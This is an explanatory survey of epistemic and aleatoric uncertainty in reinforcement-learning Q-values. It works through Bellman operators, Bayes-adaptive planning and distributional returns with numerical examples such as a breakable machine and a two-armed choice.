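# Epistemic uncertainty in Q-values and uncertainty-aware Bellman operators

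## Q-values, the Bellman equation and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many agents keep a Q-value for each possible action, which is an estimate of the total future reward that will follow from it. This estimate can be badly wrong when it is based on little experience, and the number alone doesn't show how much experience it is based on. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute it for Q-values, several of them modelled on the Bellman equation, the recursion that Q-values satisfy, but none has become standard. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) describe the existing neural-network versions as brittle, with results that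 vary from one environment to the next.

### States, policies and Q-values

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

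Suppose the owner of a machine can either run it each morning, which pays 1 and leaves the machine unchanged, or sell it, which pays 5 and ends the process. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tomorrow's payment counts for 0.9 of today's and the next day's for 0.81, so running the machine forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter.

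The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking $a$ and then following $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big].$$

$r_0$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, when actions follow $\pi$, and so on. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in both the environment and the policy. A Q-value depends on the policy as well as the action. For example, running the machine has a Q-value of 10 for an owner who will always run it, but about 5.9 for one who will toss a coin each later morning to decide whether to run or sell it. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*$, is the Q-value under the best policy.

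### The Bellman operators

Nobody needs to add up the infinite series. The value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and the Bellman operator for a fixed policy turns this remark into a calculation:

$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. The operator takes in any table of guesses and returns a new table. For the coin-tossing owner it gives $1 + 0.9 \times (\tfrac12 \times 5.9 + \tfrac12 \times 5)$, which comes to 5.9 again. A table that comes back unchanged is a fixed point, and $Q^\pi$ is the only one. The operator for optimal control replaces the average over next actions by the best of them:

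$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Its only fixed point is $Q^*$. For the machine, $1 + 0.9 \times \max(10, 5) = 10$.

Both operators are contractions, meaning that applying either one to two tables shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, where distance is the largest gap in any entry. When $T^\pi$ is applied to two tables and the results are subtracted, the rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of the old gaps, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap. The proof for $T$ also uses the fact that two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. For example, if two guesses for the value of running the machine forever are 0 and 20, a single application moves them to 1 and 19, and the gap falls from 20 to 18.

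Contraction matters because of Banach's fixed-point theorem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to show that a fixed point exists, that it is unique, and that repeated application of the operator converges to it from any starting guess. Starting from 0, the always-run owner computes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. The error shrinks from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and drops below 0.1 after 44 rounds. Any proposal to carry uncertainty through a Bellman-style equation has to be checked for the same property, because without a contraction, or some substitute for it, the computed uncertainty might depend on the starting guess or never settle.

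### Learning from targets

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities and rewards. Usually it knows neither and sees only single transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Temporal-difference learning needs only these transitions. The agent uses each one to compute a target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value, and moves its old estimate a little way towards that target. Suppose the owner who always runs the machine does not know that the value is 10 and currently guesses 4. The reward is 1, so the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The difference of 0.6 between the target and the guess is the temporal difference, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.06.

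The target was wrong by 5.4 even though the machine's payments involve no chance. The whole error came from the other estimate inside the target. Training one estimate on a target that contains another is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data). Because of bootstrapping, methods for measuring uncertainty in ordinary prediction, where the labels come from outside, do not carry over directly. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, 2025) explains that the label for the current state is a guess about the next one, so uncertainty about the current state has to include uncertainty about the states after it. When a neural network holds the Q-values, the target usually comes from a delayed copy called the target network, but the copy's values are also estimates.

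Chen and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning gets within $\varepsilon$ of the true value in all $S$ states after about $S/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if a simulator supplies a fresh next state for every state in each round. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that figure by 1,000, so estimates over long horizons can easily rest on too little data. But the bound covers every environment of that size, so it is little help in judging how far to trust a particular Q-value given the data one agent happened to collect.

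### Three actions with the same Q-value

If an episode ends after a single choice among three actions, the Q-value of each action is its mean reward.

Action A always gives a reward of 1, and the agent knows it. Action B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance; the agent has tried it 1,000 times, and the rewards averaged 1. The agent has barely tried action C. It estimates C's mean reward as 1, but the standard deviation of that estimate is also 1.

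| Action | Q-value | Standard deviation of single payments | Standard deviation of the belief about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | about 0.03 |
| C | 1 | not known | 1 |

Each payment from B lies 1 away from the mean, so the standard deviation of the average of 1,000 payments is $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$.

The third column of the table shows aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself. Someone who knew B perfectly would still not know whether the next payment will be 0 or 2, and further trials would not help. The last column shows epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what the agent has yet to learn. B has a lot of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard survey of the distinction. An agent that stores only Q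 cannot tell the three actions apart, because Q is 1 for each of them.

The belief in the last column is a posterior distribution, the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity after combining its earlier belief with the data by Bayes' rule. Suppose single payments from C follow a bell curve around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, the agent's belief about that mean is also a bell curve, and the agent now tries C and receives 3. The old belief, centred on 1, also has a standard deviation of 1, so it gets the same weight as the new payment. The posterior therefore centres on 2, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. After $n$ trials the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. After 1,000 trials the agent would know C as well as it now knows B.

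More data therefore narrows only one of the two spreads. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, the posterior for the chance of heads concentrates around 0.5, while a model of the outcomes correctly keeps half its mass at 0 and half at 1.

Confusing the two can misdirect exploration. A common exploration method chooses the action whose value could plausibly be highest, for example by scoring each action as its estimate plus two standard deviations. If the standard deviations describe beliefs about the mean, A scores 1, B scores 1.06 and C scores 3, so the agent tries C and learns about it. If they describe single payments, B scores 3, and will still score 3 after a million trials. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt,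 Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) points out that, with upper-confidence methods in general, an agent that bounds the return instead of its mean keeps choosing the noisiest action. Aleatoric uncertainty still matters. A doctor choosing between two thoroughly understood treatments with equal average results may well prefer the one with consistent results, like A, to the one with variable results, like B.

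Researchers use the two terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticises the use of each term for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from what the agent must guess and the loss for an error, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best guess. When the loss is squared error, this is the variance. In the example, the uncertainty of B then depends on what the agent must guess. The expected squared error is about 0.001 for B's mean payment but about 1.001 for its next payment, because the noise in the payment adds to the uncertainty about the mean.

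The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove also needs to specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden fair coin determines the outcome in one region, while every observation comes from another region where the coin has no effect. Any amount of further data from the second region leaves the uncertainty unchanged, but one observation from the first region removes it. Likewise, another 1,000 trials of B might not improve the agent's knowledge of C at all. An agent that can act freely can try C, but one that has to learn from a fixed record of B can't.

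### From one step to many

In a one-step problem, a belief about a Q-value is a belief about a mean reward, and the number of trials is a good guide to its uncertainty. In longer problems, uncertainty about later states must also carry back to earlier ones. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without any reward, and the agent believes state 2 is worth 10, give or take 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it should believe state 1 is worth 9, give or take 2.7, however often it has seen the step from 1 to 2. Ordinary regression does not produce this belief. Osband and colleagues consider fitting a Gaussian belief $X$ about the earlier state to a belief $Y$ about the target by minimising the expected squared difference, with $X$ and $Y$ independent. This expectation equals the squared gap between the means plus the two variances, so the best fit has the right mean but zero variance, and the uncertainty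 about the later state is lost.

Variances can obey a Bellman-style recursion, but standard deviations do not. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) compares an action that gives a single uncertain reward with one that leads down a chain of $H$ small independent rewards, where the true uncertainty about the two totals is identical. If $H = 10$ and each total has a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1, then each reward along the chain contributes a local uncertainty, the part that arises at one state and action, with a variance of 0.001. Adding the ten variances gives the correct 0.01. Adding the ten standard deviations gives about 0.32, more than three times the true value, so an agent that uses summed standard deviations as exploration bonuses will waste trials on the chain.

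Now suppose the machine can break. After each day's run it survives with probability $p$, and a broken machine pays nothing. If the owner knows that $p = 0.8$, the total reward from always running it still depends on luck: 1 if it breaks at once, 1.9 if it lasts a second day, and so on. These totals and their probabilities form the return distribution, which is aleatoric. Their mean, the Q-value, is a single number, $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.8) \approx 3.6$. If the owner instead thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the owner should also think the Q-value is equally likely to be about 3.6 or 10. These beliefs about the Q-value form the value distribution, which is epistemic. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two by treating a sample from the value distribution as the return averaged over all the luck in one environment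 that the data allow. Here the epistemic uncertainty affects the decision, since the owner should sell for 5 if $p$ is 0.8 and keep the machine if it is 1.

Proving that a recursion on whole distributions converges requires a distance between distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is weight times distance moved. (Versions of higher order $\ell$ average the $\ell$-th power of the distance moved and take the $\ell$-th root.) Action A always pays 1, while B pays 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so each half of the weight has to move by 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 1. Discounting shrinks this distance. If two people are certain that the reliable machine is worth 10 and 11 respectively, one Bellman step moves their values to 10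 and 10.9, and the distance falls from 1 to 0.9. Total variation depends only on how much two distributions overlap, so it stays at its maximum because the two beliefs never overlap. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the iteration for return distributions converges geometrically in Wasserstein distance, whereas in total variation the operator is only guaranteed not to push distributions further apart.

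### The question and the rival answers

The following are the main answers in the literature to what should be added to Q, if something must be, and whether the added term satisfies its own Bellman equation.

- Nothing needs adding, because an agent that treats its own beliefs as part of the state can compute the best way to explore from expected values alone, though O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that the computation can be intractable even for very small problems.
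- The agent should learn the full distribution of returns, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, do.
- Doubt about values comes from doubt about the environment, so the agent should keep a posterior over possible environments and derive the value distribution, or at least its variance, from that.
- The Q-function can itself be the uncertain object, which the agent learns as a distribution, for instance through an ensemble of networks whose disagreement stands for epistemic uncertainty.
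- A Bellman operator can act on beliefs directly, turning one distribution over Q-values into another, which is the proposal of van der Vaart and colleagues.
- What the agent is really uncertain about is the Bellman operator, so the posterior belongs there, according to Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*.

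## The view that one expected value is enough

Suppose an agent has a single choice left and is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a sure payment of 1 the same as an even chance of 0 or 2. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a probability for each possibility. It calculates an action's expected reward by averaging the action's mean rewards across the possible environments, weighted by probability. This average is the posterior mean, and nothing else about the agent's belief affects the choice. Actions A, B and C from the three-action example are therefore equally good last choices. The agent knows much less about C, but it has no later choice in which to use what it would learn by trying it.

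An agent usually has more choices to make after the current one, so trying C now may lead to a better choice later. The posterior mean of C's reward leaves out that benefit. One could attach a second number to Q to represent it. The argument for the plain scalar is that a single expected value can already include the benefit if the Q-value depends on both the agent's state and its beliefs.

### Beliefs as part of the state

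Let $\theta$ stand for one possible environment, and let the belief $b$ give the probability of each $\theta$. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Duff studied in a 2002 doctoral thesis, treats the pair $(s,b)$ as the state. When the agent takes action $a$, it observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. The optimal Q-value then satisfies

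$$Q^*(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')\big].$$

The expectation uses the probabilities that the belief implies for the next observation:

$$P(r,s' \mid s,b,a) = \int P(r,s' \mid s,a,\theta)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

It therefore covers both randomness within an environment and uncertainty about which environment is the real one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same recursion for the value of a state.

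The agent does not know its environment, but it can compute the transition probabilities of this enlarged process from $b$. The process is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with a complicated state. If rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the earlier contraction proof still applies and the equation has one bounded solution. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses the history of actions and observations instead of the belief, which is equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the belief.

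A policy that always takes the action with the highest such Q-value is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more reward on average over the environments the agent considers possible. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this policy selects actions both for their reward and for the information they provide, since information leads to more reward later. It therefore needs no separate exploration bonus.

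### An example with two pulls

An agent pulls one of two arms, twice, without discounting. The known arm gives a reward of 1. The unknown arm either always gives 0 or always gives 2, with equal prior probability, and one pull reveals which.

If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it gets 1 on average from that pull. If the arm paid 2, the agent pulls it again and gets another 2. If it paid 0, the agent switches and gets 1. If the agent starts with the known arm, it learns nothing, and its second pull is worth 1 whichever arm it picks. So

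$$Q(\text{unknown first}) = \tfrac12(2+2) + \tfrac12(0+1) = 2.5, \qquad Q(\text{known first}) = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

Both arms give an average reward of 1 on the first pull, so the whole difference of 0.5 is the value of the information. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) makes the general point that a value function defined on beliefs can assign high values to beliefs that contain precise information about how to collect reward.

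The same calculation shows when exploring is not worthwhile. If the known arm gives a reward of $k$, with $k$ between 1 and 2, the expected return is $2 + k/2$ from trying the unknown arm first and $2k$ from starting with the known arm. Exploring is therefore better only if $k$ is below 4/3. Adding two standard deviations to the mean gives the unknown arm a score of 3, so an agent using this rule would try it even at $k = 2.5$, a reward the unknown arm can't match, and even on the last pull. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the belief and acts as if it were true, starts with the unknown arm only half the time, so its average return is 2.25 when $k = 1$. As *Bayesian Bellman Operators* explains, a Bayesian agent explores only to the extent that exploring increases its expected return.

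A Bayes-optimal agent still earns less on average than one that knows the environment. An agent that knew the unknown arm's reward in advance would earn 4 or 2, which averages 3. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who has to brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, and so loses time in the first episode. The optimum also depends on the prior. An agent that thought the unknown arm had only a 10% chance of being good would value trying it first at 1.3, against 2 for the known arm. It would never try the unknown arm, even if that arm's reward was in fact 2.

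### The cost of planning over beliefs

The Q-value here is a single number, but the uncertainty has only moved from the Q-function's output to its input. The agent has to keep a full posterior and plan for every way it might change. With ten states and two actions, the usual belief about transitions is a table of 200 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that for many priors the set of possible beliefs is large or infinite, and that an agent that keeps learning may never return to an earlier belief. Histories are no easier to enumerate, since two actions with two possible observations each already produce more than a trillion histories in 20 steps.

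De Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, call the exact agent "hopelessly intractable", because each new data point requires another average over all possible reward and transition functions. Their method trains a neural network to summarise the history as an approximate belief, and simulates possible futures from that belief before acting. They tested it on a function-optimisation problem and a gridworld with uncertain rewards, where more planning reduced the data and running time needed for training. These results show that approximations can be useful, but not how close the agent came to the Bayes-optimal policy.

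### The mean value and the value of the mean model

A common shortcut is to hold the belief fixed during planning. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe the result as the mean MDP. The agent averages the possible environments into one and solves it as if it were real. In the two-pull example, both starting arms then have a value of 2, because the agent plans as if it will learn nothing.

The shortcut also gives wrong values when there is nothing to explore. Without discounting, the breakable machine is worth $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its daily survival chance. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the value is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so its posterior mean is 6. The average survival chance is 0.7, but a machine with that chance is worth only $1/(1-0.7) \approx 3.3$. An owner who must choose now between running the machine until it breaks and selling it for 5 should keep it, but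 would sell it if they relied on the mean model's value of 3.3.

The difference arises because survival is evidence about $p$. After one survival, the probability that $p$ is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to $0.9/(0.9+0.5) \approx 0.64$, and the machine's expected value rises to about 7.14. The Bellman equation on beliefs includes this change and gives $1 + 0.7 \times 7.14 \approx 6$. The mean model uses the same value before and after the survival, so its equation is $V = 1 + 0.7V$, which gives $V \approx 3.3$.

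Ordinary Q-learning stores one value per state and action and does not store the belief, so it does not return the posterior mean either. If it trains repeatedly on a fixed record, it settles on the value that fits the observed frequencies. With 7 survivals in 10 machine-days, that value is 3.3. Bayes' rule, starting from the same even prior, gives $p = 0.9$ a probability of about 0.33 after these data, so the posterior mean value is about 4.6. The two values would agree with unlimited data, but they differ when data are scarce, which is also when epistemic uncertainty matters most. The argument that the posterior mean is enough for a last choice therefore does not justify using the value that a standard Q-learning agent stores.

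### Decisions that depend on the spread

Even a correct posterior mean is not enough for some decisions. Suppose an operator accepts an action only if its mean reward is at least 0 with 95% probability. Actions A and B pass, but C fails because the agent's belief about C's mean reward is a normal distribution with 16% of its probability below 0. A rule that defers to a person when the estimate is poorly founded also requires the posterior's spread.

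Some aims of this kind can be rewritten as expected values. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formal specification, which could require a robot to reach its goal without entering a forbidden area. That probability is the expected value of a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so planning over beliefs works as before. A risk-averse agent can likewise maximise the expected utility of its total reward if it adds the reward collected so far to the state. But each aim needs its own calculation, because the mean computed for a risk-neutral agent does not determine the chance of a bad outcome.

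To seek or avoid epistemic risk, an agent needs more than the posterior mean of each action's value. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), for example, gives an agent a utility function that favours uncertainty about these values, as a practical substitute for Bayes-optimal exploration. The agent's expected loss relative to the optimal policy, averaged over the prior, grows only with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors.

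### Learning belief-based values without a model

The exact calculation requires a model of the environment for every hypothesis. In *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (ICML 2024), Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023) prove that an agent can, in principle, learn a Bayes-optimal policy without one. Their Q-function takes the whole history $h$ as input, and each transition gives a target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a')$. The agent keeps a posterior over the distribution of this target instead of a posterior over transitions. Averaging the target over this posterior gives the same result as the Bellman operator on histories, so a Q-function that satisfies the resulting equation is Bayes-optimal for the chosen prior and model of targets.

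The advantage is that the target is one number, however many dimensions the state has. Estimating a distribution gets harder quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Fellows and colleagues cite a standard method that needs 19 samples to estimate a two-dimensional normal distribution to a given accuracy, and 842,000 for a ten-dimensional one.

They also argue that earlier model-free Bayesian methods cannot be Bayes-optimal, because each relies on one of two shortcuts. Some hold the belief fixed. Others, including the ensembles of Osband and colleagues and Fellows's own earlier method, average the optimal Q-values of the possible environments, which amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. The two-pull example separates the three calculations:

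| Calculation | Unknown arm first | Known arm first |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updated after each pull | 2.5 | 2 |
| Belief held fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the optimal Q-values | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the value of the known arm includes the benefit of information that pulling it does not provide. If the known arm gave a reward of 1.1, an agent using these averages would pull it first and get 2.2 in total, instead of the 2.55 it could have got by trying the other arm first.

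The paper's own counterexample is the tiger problem. One door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 500. Listening costs 1 and gives an imperfect clue, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so a policy that mixes the optimal policies for the two cases opens a door at random. The right door is worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. The wrong one is worth $-500 + 0.9 \times 100 = -410$, since the mistake at least reveals where the gold is. The average is −155, whereas listening forever costs only 10. (An arithmetic slip in the published proof makes the average −27.5, which leads to the same conclusion.)

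This example is a counterexample to agents that sample an environment and act on it, but not to every agent that averages optimal Q-values. The paper also defines the second shortcut as choosing the action with the highest average. An agent following that rule would listen, because listening once and then opening the right door is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 89$ in either case. The two-pull example with a known arm giving a reward of 1.1 is a counterexample to that rule too.

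In experiments on the tiger problem, the new network came close to the Bayes-optimal return after 20 optimisation steps. These experiments used the exact posterior and a hand-coded target distribution, so they tested the Q-function and not the learned beliefs. A harder test used a 7 × 7 grid with four victims to rescue and eight hazards to avoid. After pretraining on related simulations, the agent had a single attempt in a new environment. A version whose Q-function did not take the history as input rescued a similar number of victims but hit about ten times as many hazards. This is good evidence for including the history when gathering information matters, though it comes from one small gridworld. The guarantee of Bayes-optimality holds only for complete optimisation, which is still intractable.

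No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, and later work has mostly taken other routes. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, build a posterior over optimal Q-values directly from the Bellman equations, but their agent acts on samples from it, so it does not plan for what it will learn. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to models of the environment. They train an ensemble of models on a fixed dataset, then use environments sampled from the ensemble to train a policy that uses its history. The policy maximises only expected return, but the method also reports the median return across the sampled environments to tell users what to expect before deployment, and uses the variance to indicate how reliable that estimate is.

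## The view that a distribution of returns is enough

In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns how the total reward varies from one attempt to the next, instead of only its average. The approach became popular after *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* reported large gains on Atari video games. The learned distribution describes only the uncertainty due to chance, not the uncertainty due to the agent knowing too little. It can look like a natural measure of both, because a wide distribution means that the outcome is hard to predict, and either kind of uncertainty can make it so.

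### An equation for random returns

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random discounted total of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Its mean is the Q-value. It satisfies

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ the next action, all random. The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, though they may differ on any particular run. The distributional Bellman operator takes a guessed distribution for every state and action and returns the distribution of the right-hand side. To do this, it shrinks the next distributions by $\gamma$, shifts them by the reward, and mixes them according to the probabilities of the next states and actions.

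The machine survives each day's run with probability 0.8. If the initial guess is that its return is certainly 0, the first application of the distributional Bellman operator gives a certain return of 1. The second gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 1.9 with probability 0.8. The third gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71 with probabilities 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64. Further applications approach the true return distribution, whose mean is about 3.6.

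For a fixed policy, the operator is a contraction in Wasserstein distance, and the proof follows the same three steps. Shrinking two distributions by $\gamma$ multiplies the distance between them by $\gamma$. Adding the same independent reward to both can't increase that distance. When the distributions are mixed over next states, one can move the probability separately for each next state, so the distance between the mixtures is at most the largest of the separate distances. The largest distance over all states and actions therefore falls to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, and by Banach's theorem the operator has a single fixed point, the true return distribution.

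The paper also states that each application shrinks differences in variance by a factor of $\gamma^2$, but this holds only if the two guesses agree on the means. Suppose two next states are equally likely. One guess gives both states a certain return of 0, and another gives them certain returns of 0 and 10. Every guessed distribution has zero variance, but after one application with $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance is 0 under the first guess and about 20 under the second.

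### Why choosing the best action breaks the contraction

When the goal is to find the best policy, the operator uses the return distribution of the next action with the highest mean. In the paper's counterexample, state 1 always leads to state 2, where the agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky one gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.01 and it is the better choice.

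Suppose the agent's guesses are all correct, except that it puts the risky payments 0.02 too low, at 0.99 and −1.01. The Wasserstein error is 0.02. The guessed mean is now −0.01, so the operator picks the safe action and assigns state 1 a certain return of 0. The true return from state 1 is 1.01 or −0.99, so without discounting the error there is 1, fifty times the error that caused it. The error in the mean only went from 0.02 to 0.01. A maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the numbers themselves, but the distribution that belongs to the largest mean can change completely. (Operators that sample whole tables of Q-values avoid this problem by taking the maximum inside each sampled table.)

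The means still converge to $Q^*$. If there are finitely many states and only one optimal policy, the means eventually become accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, and from then on the operator behaves as it does for a fixed policy. This takes longer when the best two actions are nearly equal in value. If they are exactly equal, the operator may switch between their distributions forever and have no fixed point. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer et al., 2025) addresses this by adding a reward for choosing randomly and letting it fade to zero, and proves convergence to one particular optimal policy.

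### Learning the distribution with a neural network

A network can't store an arbitrary distribution. The 2017 agent, called C51, uses 51 fixed values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart, and learns a probability for each. A target of exactly 1 falls midway between two of these values, so the agent puts half its probability on 0.8 and half on 1.2. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) proposes fixing the probabilities and learning the values instead. With four quantiles, the returns of action B are represented by the values 0, 0, 2 and 2.

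Earlier convergence proofs for the first kind of agent assumed a different training loss from the Kullback-Leibler divergence that C51 minimises. *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that a modified version of the algorithm converges with that loss.

C51 scored higher than DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent of the time, on 50 of 57 Atari games. Its median score was 178% of the human baseline, against 79% for DQN. Yet apart from occasional random moves, C51 always chose the action with the highest mean return, so the gains can't have come from using the spread of returns to decide what to explore.

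Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss*, look for the explanation in the training loss. They split the target distribution into a spike in the bin that contains the mean and a second distribution for the rest. This splits the loss into one term that fits the mean, as ordinary Q-learning does, and another that pulls the prediction towards the second distribution. They argue that the second term encourages exploration that takes the uncertainty of returns into account. An earlier version, *The Benefits of Being Categorical Distributional* (2021), notes that distributional agents behave much like ordinary ones when they use tables or linear models, so any benefit probably depends on the neural network. The uncertainty in this argument is also the spread of returns, so it gives an agent no particular reason to try C rather than B.

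The spread is more clearly useful for agents that want to avoid bad luck. An asset certain to return about 3.6 has the same average return as the machine that survives with probability 0.8, but in a fifth of cases the machine returns only 1. An owner who ranks options by the average of their worst fifth of outcomes values the machine at 1 and the asset at 3.6. A single Q-value can't represent this preference. The distribution also doesn't protect an agent against actions missing from its data. *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* (2026) describes how CODAC, a distributional method for learning from fixed datasets, adds separate penalties to its quantile estimates for such actions.

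### What the spread leaves out

After unlimited trials, the learned distribution for action B still has half its probability at 0 and half at 2, as it should. If the agent tries C once and receives 3, the distribution that fits this record best is a spike at 3 with no spread at all. The return distribution therefore makes C look more certain than B, although the agent knows far less about it. (A real network's prediction after one trial also depends on its initial weights and on what it has learned about similar actions.)

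*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* describes $Z$ as chance variation in what happens to the agent, "rather than some measure of uncertainty about the environment itself". The two are easily confused because the paper calls the distribution of $Z$ the "value distribution", a term that later Bayesian work uses for beliefs about the mean.

The uncertainty about B's mean after $n$ trials was the standard deviation of single payments divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The return distribution gives the standard deviation but not $n$. Schmitt and colleagues combine the two by using a model of returns to calculate how probable the observed data are under different network weights. They then derive an approximate posterior over the weights, whose variance shrinks as $1/n$. Each set of weights drawn from this posterior gives a mean return, and the spread of these means is the epistemic uncertainty.

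The spread of a learned return distribution can also come from the approximation method. The Atari games in the 2017 experiments were deterministic, but C51 often predicted a nearly bell-shaped distribution, which the paper attributes to its use of fixed values. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the shape of the predicted distribution leads agents to unfamiliar states. In a 50 × 50 grid without rewards, agents chose the action whose predicted returns had the highest variance, or the highest value of a similar statistic. How much they explored depended strongly on whether the network used fixed values or quantiles. If the spread reliably measured missing knowledge, the choice between fixed values and quantiles should have mattered much less.

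### Splitting the total variance

Suppose the agent draws an environment $\theta$ from its beliefs and then a return $Z$ by chance within that environment. The law of total variance separates the two sources of spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\theta]\big).$$

The first term is the average variance of the return within an environment, which is aleatoric. The second is the variance of the mean return across environments, which is epistemic. Luis and colleagues define a Bellman operator for the whole distribution of that mean, not just its variance.

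For the owner who thinks the machine's daily survival chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the numbers are:

| Survival chance | Mean return | Variance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The average of the two variances is 2.35, and the variance of the two means is 10.33. The total is 12.68, about four fifths of it epistemic. If the owner ran many such machines with the same survival chance and learned the distribution of their returns, the variance of that distribution would approach 4.70 or 0, depending on which chance was true. It would not include the 10.33, which comes from the owner not knowing the survival chance.

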